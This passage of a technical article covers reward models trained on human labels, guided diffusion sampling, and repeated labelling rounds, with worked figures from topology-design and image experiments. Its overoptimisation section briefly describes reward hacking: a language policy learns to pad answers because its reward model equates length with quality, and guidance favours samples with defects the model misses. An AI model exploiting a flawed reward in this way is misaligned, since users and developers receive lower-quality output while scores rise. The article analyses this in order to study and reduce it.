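# Repeated human labelling of a generator's own samples and its effect on reward model quality

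## Reward models, guided generation and rounds of labelling

A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements to predict how a person would judge a sample. Developers use reward models to steer generators, which produce images, designs or text, towards output that people would approve of. The first labels usually describe samples that the generator produced before steering. Steering changes the generator's output, so the reward model ends up scoring samples unlike those it was trained on. One response is repeated labelling, in which people also label the steered generator's output and developers update the reward model with the new labels.

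This section uses an example from topology optimisation, in which an engineer specifies loads, supports and an amount of material, and looks for a layout of the material that carries the loads. TopoDiff, a diffusion model for this task, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture of a structure remains. Some of its structures have defects that an engineer spots at once, such as a beam that stops short of its support or an island of material attached to nothing. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*, showed annotators grids of these pictures and had them click a button under each defective one. A session took under two minutes and typically yielded more than 20 labelled structures. The researchers trained a small classifier for each defect, often on fewer than 100 labels, and used the classifiers to steer TopoDiff without changing its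 weights. The method comes from Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), who used it in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* to remove things like watermarks from generated images.

### From clicks to a probability

Each click gives a binary label: $y = 1$ for a good sample, $y = 0$ for a bad one. The reward model estimates

$$r(x) = P(y = 1 \mid x),$$

the probability that a person would call sample $x$ good. Write $\hat r(x)$ for the estimate. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the labelled samples:

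$$-\big[\,y \log \hat r(x) + (1-y)\log(1-\hat r(x))\,\big].$$

Under this loss, a bad sample with a score of 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with a score of 0.99 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes contribute the most to the total. The average loss is lowest when $\hat r(x)$ equals the true probability, so given enough labels, one can read the score as a probability.

Yoon and colleagues made the reward model deliberately pessimistic by multiplying the loss term for good samples by a weight $\alpha$ below 1, so that accepting a bad image is penalized more than rejecting a good one. The score that minimizes the expected loss is then $\alpha r/(\alpha r + 1 - r)$, where $r$ is the probability that people would approve the sample. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a sample that people would approve nine times in ten gets a score of about 0.47.

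Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of the unguided generator's samples. The aim is to sample instead from

$$p_{\text{target}}(x) \propto p(x)\,r(x).$$

This is equivalent to drawing samples from the original generator and keeping each with probability $r(x)$. Bad structures become rare, and good ones keep roughly their old proportions among themselves. Reweighting cannot add new structures, so if TopoDiff never generates a sound bridge for some load, the reweighted samples won't include one either.

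### Guidance

Guidance reaches for the same target without throwing samples away. At each step a diffusion model draws a slightly less noisy picture $x$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. To favour good outcomes, multiply that Gaussian by the reward. *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the derivation for classifiers in general: approximate the log of the classifier's output by a straight line near the current point, with gradient $g = \nabla_x \log \hat r$. The log-density of the step becomes

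$$-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + x^\top g + \text{const},$$

and completing the square gives a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean $\mu + \Sigma g$. With a strength coefficient $\lambda$ in front, the rule that Kim and colleagues use is

$$\mu' = \mu + \lambda\,\Sigma\,\nabla_x \log \hat r(x).$$

Each denoising step moves the sample slightly in the direction that raises the predicted chance of a good label. The target distribution is proportional to $p(x)\hat r(x)$ when $\lambda = 1$ and, heuristically, to $p(x)\hat r(x)^\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is larger, which penalizes low scores more heavily.

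Almost all of these steps operate on partly noised samples, and a classifier trained only on finished samples guides them poorly. Yoon and colleagues tried using such a classifier and got poor results; *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the gradients as weak or misaligned at high noise. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on noised copies of the labelled samples, using the noise levels the generator passes through and keeping the original labels. The classifier then estimates $r_t(x_t) = P(y=1 \mid x_t)$, the chance that the finished sample will be good given its noisy state at step $t$.

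Alternatively, one can use the diffusion model to estimate the finished picture from the noisy one and classify the estimate. This allows the use of an ordinary pretrained image network, which is very helpful when labels are few. However, according to *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023), the gradient is then based on an approximation of the final image and may point in the wrong direction. Even a classifier trained on noisy images has little information to use early in the process, when the picture is mostly noise. Kim and colleagues found their floating-material predictions unreliable at high noise and applied that guidance only in the later steps.

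### The loop

Yoon and colleagues write the labelling loop as a short algorithm, modelled loosely on DAgger, an imitation-learning method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner's own behaviour leads to:

1. Draw samples from the unguided generator, and have a person label them.
2. Train the first-round reward model on these labels.
3. Draw new samples under guidance from the current reward model, and have a person label those.
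4. Add the new labels to the pool, retrain, and return to step 3 for as many rounds as wanted.

People provide the labels in step 3. Using the reward model's own predictions as labels instead would give no new information about where the model is wrong.

Language model developers run a similar loop with other parts. Annotators usually choose between two responses to the same prompt instead of marking one response good or bad. The Bradley-Terry formula turns such choices into scores. As Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, set it out, the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ for prompt $x$ is

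$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,a) - R(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the negative log of this probability for the choices that people actually made. Only differences count. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that adding any constant to all scores for a prompt leaves the formula unchanged, so a high score means "better than the alternatives" and not "acceptable". A binary label does carry that absolute information.

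Developers then train the generator itself, called the policy in this setting, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,a)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Zhao derives the ideal solution, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\exp(R(x,a)/\beta)$. With $R = \log \hat r$ and $\beta = 1/\lambda$, this is exactly $p\,\hat r^\lambda$, the target of guidance. Strong guidance and a weak KL penalty therefore have the same target, though both procedures only approximate it in practice. Policy training also changes the generator's weights, while guidance does not.

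### Two kinds of shift

Researchers call a sample "out-of-distribution" when it differs from the reward model's training data, which can happen for two reasons. Optimisation shift occurs when guidance pushes TopoDiff towards kinds of structure that were rare or absent in the first labelled batch, even though the loads and supports are unchanged. Input shift occurs when an engineer asks for a load arrangement that no labelled example had, and it would occur even without guidance.

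A second round of labels directly targets optimisation shift, because the annotators look at the samples that steering produces. It reduces input shift only if the new batch includes new inputs or if the defects look similar across inputs. Optimisation shift also returns, because changing the reward model changes the guided output.

The language model literature has a close precedent for the distinction. Lin and colleagues test "prompt shift" and "response shift" separately. For prompt shift they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles; for response shift they kept the source of prompts and generated fresh responses with another model, before and after preference training. (Response shift is the wider notion, since responses can change for reasons other than optimisation.)

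LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses affect one reward model that scores summaries. The model picked the preferred summary 72.3% of the time on familiar English material, 70.3% when the prompts were unfamiliar, and 65.7% when the responses were. The unfamiliar material was machine translation into French, Spanish and German, which is very different from what an optimiser finds, so I would not read the gap as an estimate of optimisation shift. It does suggest that reward models can be more sensitive to unfamiliar responses than to unfamiliar prompts.

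### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. In Zhao's example of verbosity, annotators prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out qualifications, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy learns to pad its answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same thing can happen under guidance. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 unguided structures are good and 500 are bad. The reward model scores every good one 0.95 and 450 of the bad ones 0.05. The other 50 bad structures have a defect that it misses, so they are false acceptances (bad samples scored as good), with a score of 0.99. If guidance reached its target $p\,\hat r^\lambda$ exactly, 13.2% of the guided samples would be bad at $\lambda = 1$ and 10.2% at $\lambda = 3$. At $\lambda = 20$ the share would rise to 18.6%,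 even though the average score increases with $\lambda$ throughout. Strong guidance removes nearly all the bad structures that the reward model detects, but it also increases the share with the missed defect, because they score higher than the good ones.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that true reward levelled off and in some cases fell when they ran policy training on language models for long enough. They measured true reward with a gold reward model, a strong reward model that stands in for human labellers in simulations.

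### What "reward model quality" can mean

Claims that a second round of labelling improves a reward model are based on several measures, and a model that improves on one may not improve on the others.

Held-out accuracy is the most common measure of reward model quality. For binary labels, it is the share of unseen samples whose score falls on the correct side of a threshold such as 0.5. For comparisons, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, with ties counting half.

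A reward model is well calibrated if its scores match how often people approve the samples, so that people approve about 80% of those scored 0.8. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. In LeVine and colleagues' translation tests, this error was 14.5% on familiar material and 20.0% on unfamiliar responses. When they scrambled responses to varying degrees, calibration was worst under mild scrambling, which lowered accuracy but not yet confidence. Guided samples probably resemble the mildly scrambled responses, since guidance starts from the generator's ordinary output.

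One can also compute accuracy on guided samples alone, which requires fresh labels after each change of reward model. Another option is to ignore the reward model's scores and count how often the guided generator fails. Users care about this failure rate, but measuring it takes many labels. Yoon and colleagues trained on tens of labels and needed thousands to evaluate the result. The failure rate also doesn't measure lost variety, since a generator that always drew the same flawless bracket would have a failure rate of zero.

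Held-out accuracy can rise while the failure rate barely changes, and the invented example shows one reason. Suppose the reward model also falsely rejects 50 of the good structures, giving each a score of 0.05. Its accuracy is then 90%, and at $\lambda = 1$ the guided generator fails 14.3% of the time. Correcting every false rejection raises accuracy to 95% but lowers the failure rate only to 13.2%. Correcting the false acceptances instead also raises accuracy to 95%, but cuts the failure rate to 5.5%. Accuracy weights the two errors equally, but guidance suppresses falsely rejected samples while the generator keeps producing falsely accepted ones.

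A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on the samples used to test it. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and responses from a public dataset. The model trained only on the dataset's responses ranked 76.2% of the dataset's pairs correctly, but 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The model trained entirely on the policy's outputs ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Anyone choosing between these two by accuracy on the public dataset would pick the one that does worse on the text it has to score. The policy generated these outputs before it was trained against a reward model, so the figures do not include any shift in its outputs caused by that training.

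Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave likely responses nearly equal scores, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. They prove that the training time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Their theorem covers policy training, but guidance has a similar problem. A classifier that scores every good structure 0.51 and every bad one 0.49 has perfect accuracy, but if half the unguided samples are bad, 49% of samples would still be bad with guidance at $\lambda = 1$.

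Reward model accuracy is still useful. In simulated control tasks, *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, because only the ranking matters there.

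## What labels on guided samples teach the reward model

Guidance from the first-round reward model changes which samples annotators see in the second round, and therefore which of the reward model's errors their labels can correct.

Yoon and colleagues give enough numbers to work this out for one task. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, most pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the catch. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet therefore puts human faces in most of its tench pictures. To remove the faces, the researchers labelled an image bad if it showed a face and good otherwise, even if hands or arms were visible. Without guidance, 68.6% of the model's tench images were bad.

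The first-round reward model was trained on 10 bad and 10 good unguided images. The second-round model was trained on those 20 plus 20 newly labelled images, 10 bad and 10 good, generated under the first model's guidance. Half the training images were still bad, but the 10 new bad ones had all appeared despite that guidance.

Replacing the old labels with the new ones would be risky. Guided samples contain few of the defects that the first-round model already suppresses, so a model trained on these samples alone might start accepting those defects again. To keep the information from the old labels, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their reward models on the second-round labels and then averaged the predictions of the old and new models.

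### What gets past a filter

A filter is simpler to analyse than guidance because it selects among the generator's samples without changing them. Yoon and colleagues also tested a filter by generating tench images without guidance and discarding those that the first-round model scored below 0.5. The filter accepted 28.2% of the images, and 32.0% of the accepted ones were bad. Out of 100 unguided images, about 28.2 × 0.32 = 9 are therefore false acceptances, meaning bad images that pass the filter. The other entries in this table can be calculated from the overall share of bad images. They are approximate because the published figures are averages over five trials.

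| Outcome | Per 100 labels on unfiltered images | Per 100 labels on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Good, accepted | 19.2 | 68.0 |
| Bad, accepted (false acceptance) | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| Bad, rejected | 59.6 | 0 |
| Good, rejected (false rejection) | 12.2 | 0 |

About 60 of the 100 unfiltered labels go to bad images that the model already rejects. Labelling only accepted images avoids this waste. If $a$ is the acceptance rate, then

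$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{P(\text{bad and accepted})}{a},$$

so filtering multiplies the number of false acceptances per label by $1/a$, which is about 3.5 here.

The gain from labelling accepted samples is small when the filter accepts most samples. In another task, removing distorted pictures of bedrooms, only 12.6% of unguided images were bad, and a filter with the same threshold accepted 74.5% of all unguided images. Labelling the accepted images would expose only 1.3 times as many false acceptances per label as labelling unguided ones.

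Most of the false acceptances in the fish task had high scores. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter accepted 25.5% of images, and 29.8% of those were bad. That is 7.6 false acceptances per 100 unguided images, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes only about one in six. Labelling them can help more. Yoon and colleagues gave good images a weight of 0.1 in the loss for this task, so a bad image with a score of 0.8 adds about 70 times as much to the loss as a good image with the same score. The false acceptances therefore have by far the most influence when they refit the model.

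The filter also let through more bad images than a well-fitted model would with this loss. Good images made up half of the training set but only 31.4% of the generator's output, which raises their effective weight from 0.1 to about 0.22. With that weight, a perfectly fitted model would score an image above 0.5 only if its chance of being good was at least 82%, but 68% of the accepted images were good. People can easily tell whether a picture shows a face, so the shortfall probably comes from training on only 20 images, and more labels should reduce it.

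### How guided samples differ

Guidance with the same first-round reward model left 17.8% of images bad, fewer than either filter did. Labelling 100 guided images would therefore expose at most about 18 false acceptances, twice as many as labelling unguided images but fewer than labelling filtered ones. Guided samples are still the better choice for developers who plan to use guidance, because they contain the steered generator's errors. With equal numbers of labels, Yoon and colleagues got better results from several rounds than from one.

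Some of those errors would hardly ever appear in a filtered batch. A filter makes each accepted sample only $1/a$ times as common as before. Exact reweighting to $p\,\hat r^\lambda$ multiplies a sample's frequency by $\hat r^\lambda/Z$, which is at most $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $\hat r^\lambda$ over unguided samples. Guidance as implemented in practice has no such limit. Suppose that a defect occurs once in 10,000 unguided samples and that guidance raises this to 2 in 100. Finding two cases would then take about 100 labels on average with guided samples and about 20,000 with unguided ones.

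*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows how far practical guidance can stray from the reweighted distribution. At each step, exact guidance needs an average over all the finished samples that the current noisy one could become. Most implementations estimate this average from a few such samples, or even one. The paper solves one case exactly, in which the unguided samples follow a Gaussian with variance $v$ and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. Exact guidance of strength $\lambda$ reduces the variance to $v/(1+2\lambda v)$, while the one-sample estimate reduces it to $v e^{-2\lambda v}$. When $\lambda v = 1$, exact guidance keeps 33% of the variance and moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target. The one-sample estimate keeps 14% and moves the mean past the target by about 8% of the original distance. Using more samples per step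 reduces these errors only slowly.

A reward model trained on noised images, like the one for the fish, estimates the average directly. A perfect model would avoid this error at $\lambda = 1$. But Yoon and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ for the fish, where even a perfect model gives the wrong gradient, because the average of $\hat r^5$ is not the fifth power of the average of $\hat r$. Guidance may also have created defects in the topology experiments of Kim and colleagues, where floating material became slightly more common after the first round of feedback.

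Guidance can produce bad samples even when the reward model scores them correctly. Dandapanthula and Boffi give an extreme example with two equally common, well-separated clusters, one good and one bad, and a reward that is constant within each. The scores are correct, but their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the estimated guidance leaves half of the samples in the bad cluster. Labelling those samples as bad would not improve the reward model. Developers can identify such cases by comparing the labels with the scores. A low score on a bad sample indicates a failure of guidance, while a high score is a false acceptance that the label can help to correct.

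The remaining failures may also be milder than the original ones. In the bedroom task, Yoon and colleagues judged by eye that the bad images generated with guidance were less severely broken than those generated without it. Labels on these milder failures help locate the boundary between good and bad images, though annotators are probably less consistent near that boundary.

### Labelling the highest-scoring samples

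Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had already used a similar strategy in robotics, in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. They trained a classifier to recognise success from camera images, then trained a robot arm to maximise the log of the classifier's score. At regular intervals, a person labelled the image with the highest score since the last query. The researchers also tried the common approach of labelling the images the classifier was least certain about, but the results were not very good. They reason that the robot seeks out high scores, so the errors it exploits are false acceptances, which occur only among high-scoring images.

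Labelling a few dozen high-scoring images helped a robot learn two of three tasks, each of which also had 80 example images of success. Without these labels, the robot failed every trial of all three tasks. With 25 labels, it pushed a mug onto a coaster in 6 of 10 trials, and with 50, it draped a cloth over a box in all 10. It failed all 10 trials of putting a book on a shelf, even with 75 labels.

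The robot succeeded in every trial of all three tasks only when the researchers combined the queries with a method that treats every image from the robot's own behaviour as a failure by default. A "success" label then corrects a false rejection and adds a new example to the training set, while a "failure" label changes nothing because the image already counts as a failure.

### Good samples that annotators never see

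Labels on accepted samples cannot directly correct false rejections, because annotators never see the rejected samples. In the fish example, the filter rejects 39% of good images (12.2 of every 31.4), and none of these errors appear in a second-round batch of accepted images.

Suppose the first-round model gives low scores to all pictures with hands, because hands and faces often occur together. Pictures of a fish in someone's hands, with no face in view, would then disappear from the filtered output. The annotators would not see any in the second round, so the new labels would not correct their low scores. The failure rate could fall from round to round while the generator lost a category of good pictures.

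Guidance makes low-scoring samples rare rather than removing them as a filter would. Under exact reweighting with $\lambda = 5$, a good sample scored 0.5 becomes 32 times rarer relative to one scored 1. Yoon and colleagues' pessimistic loss adds to the problem by producing more false rejections.

The existing experiments could easily have missed such a loss of diversity. Yoon and colleagues measured the share of good images with human labels but judged diversity only by looking at the samples. Kim and colleagues report no noticeable loss, but they measured only failure rates.

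Learning theorists call this problem "apple tasting", because tasting an apple is the only way to find out whether it is good. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item in a sequence and sees the true label only after predicting 1. The learner succeeds if its excess mistakes grow more slowly than the number of items. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) keeps this feedback rule but lets the learner choose which item to judge next, much as a developer chooses which samples to send for labelling.

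One remedy from this literature is to label a random sample of the rejected items. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies this to a classifier that predicts when an expert would disagree with a rule of thumb. The system consults the expert when the classifier predicts disagreement, so without random checks it would miss the cases where the classifier wrongly predicts agreement. Some of the rule's actions are much more common than others, so the method keeps a separate count of errors for each action. Developers of a topology generator could likewise take a separate random sample of rejected structures for each kind of defect.

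For the fish, this means mixing some unguided images into the second-round batch. About 17% of the rejected images are good (12.2 out of 71.8). Labelling 80 accepted and 20 rejected images would expose about 26 false acceptances and 3 false rejections, while labelling 100 accepted images would expose 32 and none. Replacing the 20 rejected images with unguided images chosen regardless of score would expose about 27 and 2. Rejected images are easy to find, because the reward model can score any number of unguided samples without human help. The extra labels also give a rough estimate of how many good samples the model rejects. The first-round labels are a poor substitute, because the model has already been fitted to them and its scores will seldom contradict them.

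People can also label samples that come from neither the steered nor the unsteered system. The method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) constructs hypothetical behaviour for people to label, so the labels can cover situations that no policy could reach in the training environment.

### DAgger and its error bounds

The labelling loop is adapted from DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger's mathematical guarantee does not extend to reward models that steer generators.

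In DAgger, the learner is a policy that copies an expert, for example a program that learns to steer a racing kart from a human player. Ordinary imitation trains the policy only on the situations, or states, that the expert encountered. DAgger adds the policy's own states:

1. Record the expert's behaviour and train a policy on it.
2. Let the policy act, and have the expert give the correct action for every state it reaches.
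3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. Return to step 2 for as many rounds as wanted, then keep the policy that does best on validation.

In the kart game, more laps by the expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track. The laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

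Ross and colleagues also tested a version in which the expert takes some of the actions during data collection, which resembles mixing unguided samples into a batch. In *Super Mario Bros.*, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, the final policy travelled 3,030 on average when the expert's share of actions halved each round, compared with 2,980 when the policy collected all the later data alone. The researchers suggest that the policy on its own produced many near-identical examples of Mario stuck against an obstacle. The difference in distance is small, so this is only weak evidence for mixing.

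The theory concerns how errors accumulate over a task of $T$ steps. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states. A mistake can take it to states the expert never reached, where it may err at every remaining step. There are $T$ chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to up to $T$ errors, so the expected number of extra errors can reach $T^2\epsilon$.

Now suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself. It then makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average. If each mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Ross and colleagues give a formula for one case where errors compound, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

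The linear bound is useful only if $u$ is small, which is true when the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that DAgger's advantage over ordinary imitation is smaller than researchers had thought, although *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) still presents the change from quadratic to linear growth as DAgger's advantage. With the log loss, ordinary imitation of a deterministic expert also achieves linear growth if the policy shares its parameters across steps. Foster, Block and Misra prove that methods like DAgger cannot improve on this without further assumptions, but they expect that labelling the learner's own states often helps in practice.

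DAgger guarantees that repeated rounds produce a policy with low error on the states it visits. After roughly $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies has an average loss on its own states within about $1/T$ of $\epsilon_N$, the loss of the best single policy on the states from all rounds. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited samples in each round. With few samples per round, the basic version of the theorem needs on the order of $T^2$ rounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the bounds depend on such assumptions and do not guarantee performance with finite data.

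Guided diffusion does not meet these conditions. The fish generator takes 1,000 denoising steps per image, so if each step counts as a decision, the theorem requires at least about 1,000 rounds, but Yoon and colleagues ran three. Their reward models are also neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights.

The labels also carry less information than those in DAgger, where an expert supplies the correct action at every state the policy visits. An annotator of generated images supplies one bit about a finished picture, which does not indicate how any denoising step should have gone differently. The noised copies used as training examples for the earlier steps do not solve this. Unless guidance is exact, their distribution differs from that of the noisy pictures the sampler passed through.

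Low classification error also guarantees less for a reward model than for a policy. A policy's predictions are its actions, but guidance depends on the gradient of the reward model's score, and classification accuracy does not measure that gradient.

A simpler bound does hold. Every bad guided sample either scores below the threshold or is a false acceptance, so

$$P(\text{bad}) \le P(\hat r < 0.5) + P(\hat r \ge 0.5 \text{ and bad}).$$

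If guidance brings nearly all samples above the threshold and few of those are false acceptances, then few samples are bad. But both probabilities are for samples guided by the current reward model, so checking the bound after refitting requires new labels on samples guided by the refitted model.

This bound also doesn't cover good samples that the generator has stopped producing. DAgger doesn't need to cover states that its policy never visits, because the policy only has to act well in the states it reaches, but a generator that should sample in proportion to $p(x)\,r(x)$ has to keep producing every kind of good sample.

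## Second-round labelling in image and structure generation

Yoon and colleagues used three rounds of labelling to reduce the share of tench images showing a human face from 68.6% to 2.2%. Kim and colleagues measured a much smaller gain from a second round in topology optimisation, where the share of structures with boundary defects fell from 31.3% to 28.7%. Only the tench experiment controlled for the number of labels.

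### Removing faces from the fish pictures

The reward model for the fish was half of a U-Net, a network that diffusion models often use for denoising, with a last layer that outputs a single score. Yoon and colleagues started it from random weights, so it learned about faces only from the labelled images. To get more training data from 20 images, they made 10 to 20 altered copies of each by flipping, rotating, cropping and changing its colours. They trained the first model for 500 steps.

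For the second round, they trained for 1,000 steps on the original 20 images and the 20 guided ones. For the third, they added 10 bad and 10 good images generated under the second model's guidance and trained for 1,500 steps on all 60. All the labelling took at most three minutes.

The share of bad images was 17.8% after one round, 7.5% after two and 2.2% after three. More labels usually improve a reward model, whichever images they describe, so Yoon and colleagues also trained models on 40 and 60 images taken entirely from the unguided generator, again half good and half bad. They trained the 60-image model for 3,000 steps, the same number as the three rounds combined.

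| Training labels | Bad images, all labels from the unguided generator | Bad images, labels collected in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 40 | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 6.8% | 2.2% |

Most of the improvement came from having more labels. Going from 20 to 60 unguided labels lowered the bad share by 11.0 percentage points. Collecting the labels in rounds lowered it by another 4.6 points, so the model from three rounds let through about a third as many faces as the control. Adding one batch of 20 guided images lowered the bad share nearly as much as adding 40 unguided ones (to 7.5%, compared with 6.8%).

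Each figure is an average over five trials of 1,000 judged images each, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points for the models with 40 labels and 0.4 points for those with 60. Random variation in the generated test images cannot explain gaps of 3.2 and 4.6 points. Reward models also vary depending on which small set of images they were trained on, and five trials give only a rough estimate of that variation.

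The researchers did all the labelling themselves, for training and the final evaluation. They argue that outside annotators were unnecessary because the criterion is clear. The paper does not mention hiding from the labellers which method produced each image, so their expectations could have influenced borderline cases, such as a blurred face or one turned away from the camera. Such cases seem unlikely to account for the difference between 2.2% and 6.8%.

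Judging diversity only by eye is a more serious weakness, because the share of bad images could also have fallen if the model had become stricter and rejected more good images. One could check this by measuring the share of good images that show hands or arms in each round. If it fell, the model would be removing people in general and not just faces.

### How many images people had to look at

The control equalises the number of training labels, but guided batches take longer to collect because bad images are rarer in them. The published shares allow an estimate:

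- In an unguided batch, 31.4% of images are good, so finding 10 good ones takes about 10/0.314 = 32 images. The 10 bad ones turn up along the way.
- Under guidance from the first model, 17.8% are bad, so finding 10 bad ones takes about 56 images.
- Under guidance from the second model, 7.5% are bad, so it takes about 133.

Three rounds therefore require looking at about 221 images to get 60 training labels, compared with about 96 for the control with 60 labels. The estimate roughly fits the reported labelling time. In the bedroom task, the researchers labelled about 900 images in 15 minutes, or one per second. At that pace, 221 images would take just under four minutes.

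The second round shows no clear advantage per image viewed. Two rounds require viewing about 88 images and leave 7.5% bad, while the 60-label control requires about 96 and leaves 6.8%. The third round has no matching control, but viewing 221 unguided images would yield about 69 good ones, enough for a balanced training set of 138. Extrapolating the trend of the unguided models to 138 labels gives a bad share of roughly 3%, not far from the 2.2% left after three rounds. The trend is based on only three points, so it shows only that the advantage per image viewed could be small.

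About 160 of the 221 images would go unused, most of them good images from the guided batches. Keeping them would take no extra work, but additional good images did not reliably help elsewhere. In four other tasks, Yoon and colleagues compared a reward model trained on equal numbers of good and bad images with one trained on the same bad images and about five times as many good ones. The larger set gave better results for handwritten sevens and slightly better ones for bedrooms, but worse results for watermarks on pictures of churches and for unwanted text in pictures of people.

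Each successful round leaves a smaller share of bad images, so the next round takes more labelling. If 2.2% of images were bad, finding 10 more bad ones would take about 455 images, and at 1.0% it would take 1,000. The researchers did not use rounds in the other four tasks, where between 11% and 24% of unguided images were bad, because they estimated that a second round might require labelling about 1,000 good images to find 10 bad ones. For faces, even a fourth round would take only about eight minutes at one image per second. The extra labelling would matter much more where judging a sample takes minutes, as it might for a detailed engineering design.

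### Stronger guidance with the same labels

Yoon and colleagues lowered the bad share again, from 2.2% to 1.0%, without any new labels. They kept the third-round reward model and the same guidance strength but used the model more intensively during sampling. At each denoising step, the procedure is:

1. Estimate the finished image from the current noisy one, using ordinary guidance.
2. Change that estimate by five small steps in the direction that raises the log of the reward.
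3. Work out what noise would connect the current image to the changed estimate, and use it for the denoising step.
4. Add noise again to return to the earlier noise level, and repeat, for four passes in total.

The researchers call the middle two steps "backward guidance" and the repetition "recurrence". Recurrence alone roughly quadruples the number of denoising steps, and the reward gradients add more computation.

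In the four tasks with a single round of labels, similar techniques cut the remaining bad share by 30% to 70%. These tasks combined several reward models because they had few bad examples. In the bedroom task, the bad share fell from 4.56% to 1.36%. The third round of fish labels cut the bad share by 71%, so extra computation sometimes achieved about as much as another round of labels.

Stronger guidance can remove bad images that the reward model already scores low, but correcting false acceptances, bad images that it scores high, requires new labels. For the fish, Yoon and colleagues report results for stronger guidance only with the third-round model, not the first-round model, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 17.8% to 2.2% stronger guidance alone could have achieved.

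### Defects in generated structures

Kim and colleagues used one classifier for boundary defects, where a structure fails to connect properly to a support or loaded edge, and another for floating material, which includes broken or weakly attached members as well as isolated islands. The boundary classifier takes the loads and supports as input along with the picture, which does not show where the supports are. The floating-material classifier takes only the picture.

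TopoDiff already uses two networks for guidance. One predicts how much a structure will give under load, and the other detects floating material. The topology researchers combined the gradients from these networks with those from their human-trained classifiers. Floating material was already much rarer than boundary defects before any human feedback, probably because TopoDiff had a detector for floating material but none for boundary defects.

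The second-round system averages the predictions of the original classifiers and the fine-tuned ones. The researchers compared it with the first-round classifiers and the original TopoDiff on 100 sets of loads and supports drawn at random from the TopoDiff dataset. Each of the three systems generated three structures per set, 900 in total. A human evaluator judged them by the same criteria as in training. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

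| Defect | Original TopoDiff | First-round classifiers | First- and second-round classifiers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary defect | 48.3% (145 of 300) | 31.3% (94 of 300) | 28.7% (86 of 300) |
| Floating material | Slightly below 7.3% | 7.3% (22 of 300) | 4.67% (14 of 300) |

These figures come from the August 2025 preprint. *A Human-Guided Generative Model Based on Diffusion Processes for Topology Optimization*, by the same three researchers (Kim, Kim and Park) in the *Journal of Computational Design and Engineering*, appears to be a later, revised version.

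The first round of feedback prevented 51 of the 145 boundary defects. The second round prevented 8 of the remaining 94. It also lowered the count for floating material from 22 to 14.

### Testing the second-round gain

Both second-round gains are small enough to be chance. If two systems fail at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ independent samples each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

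With $n = 300$, this gives:

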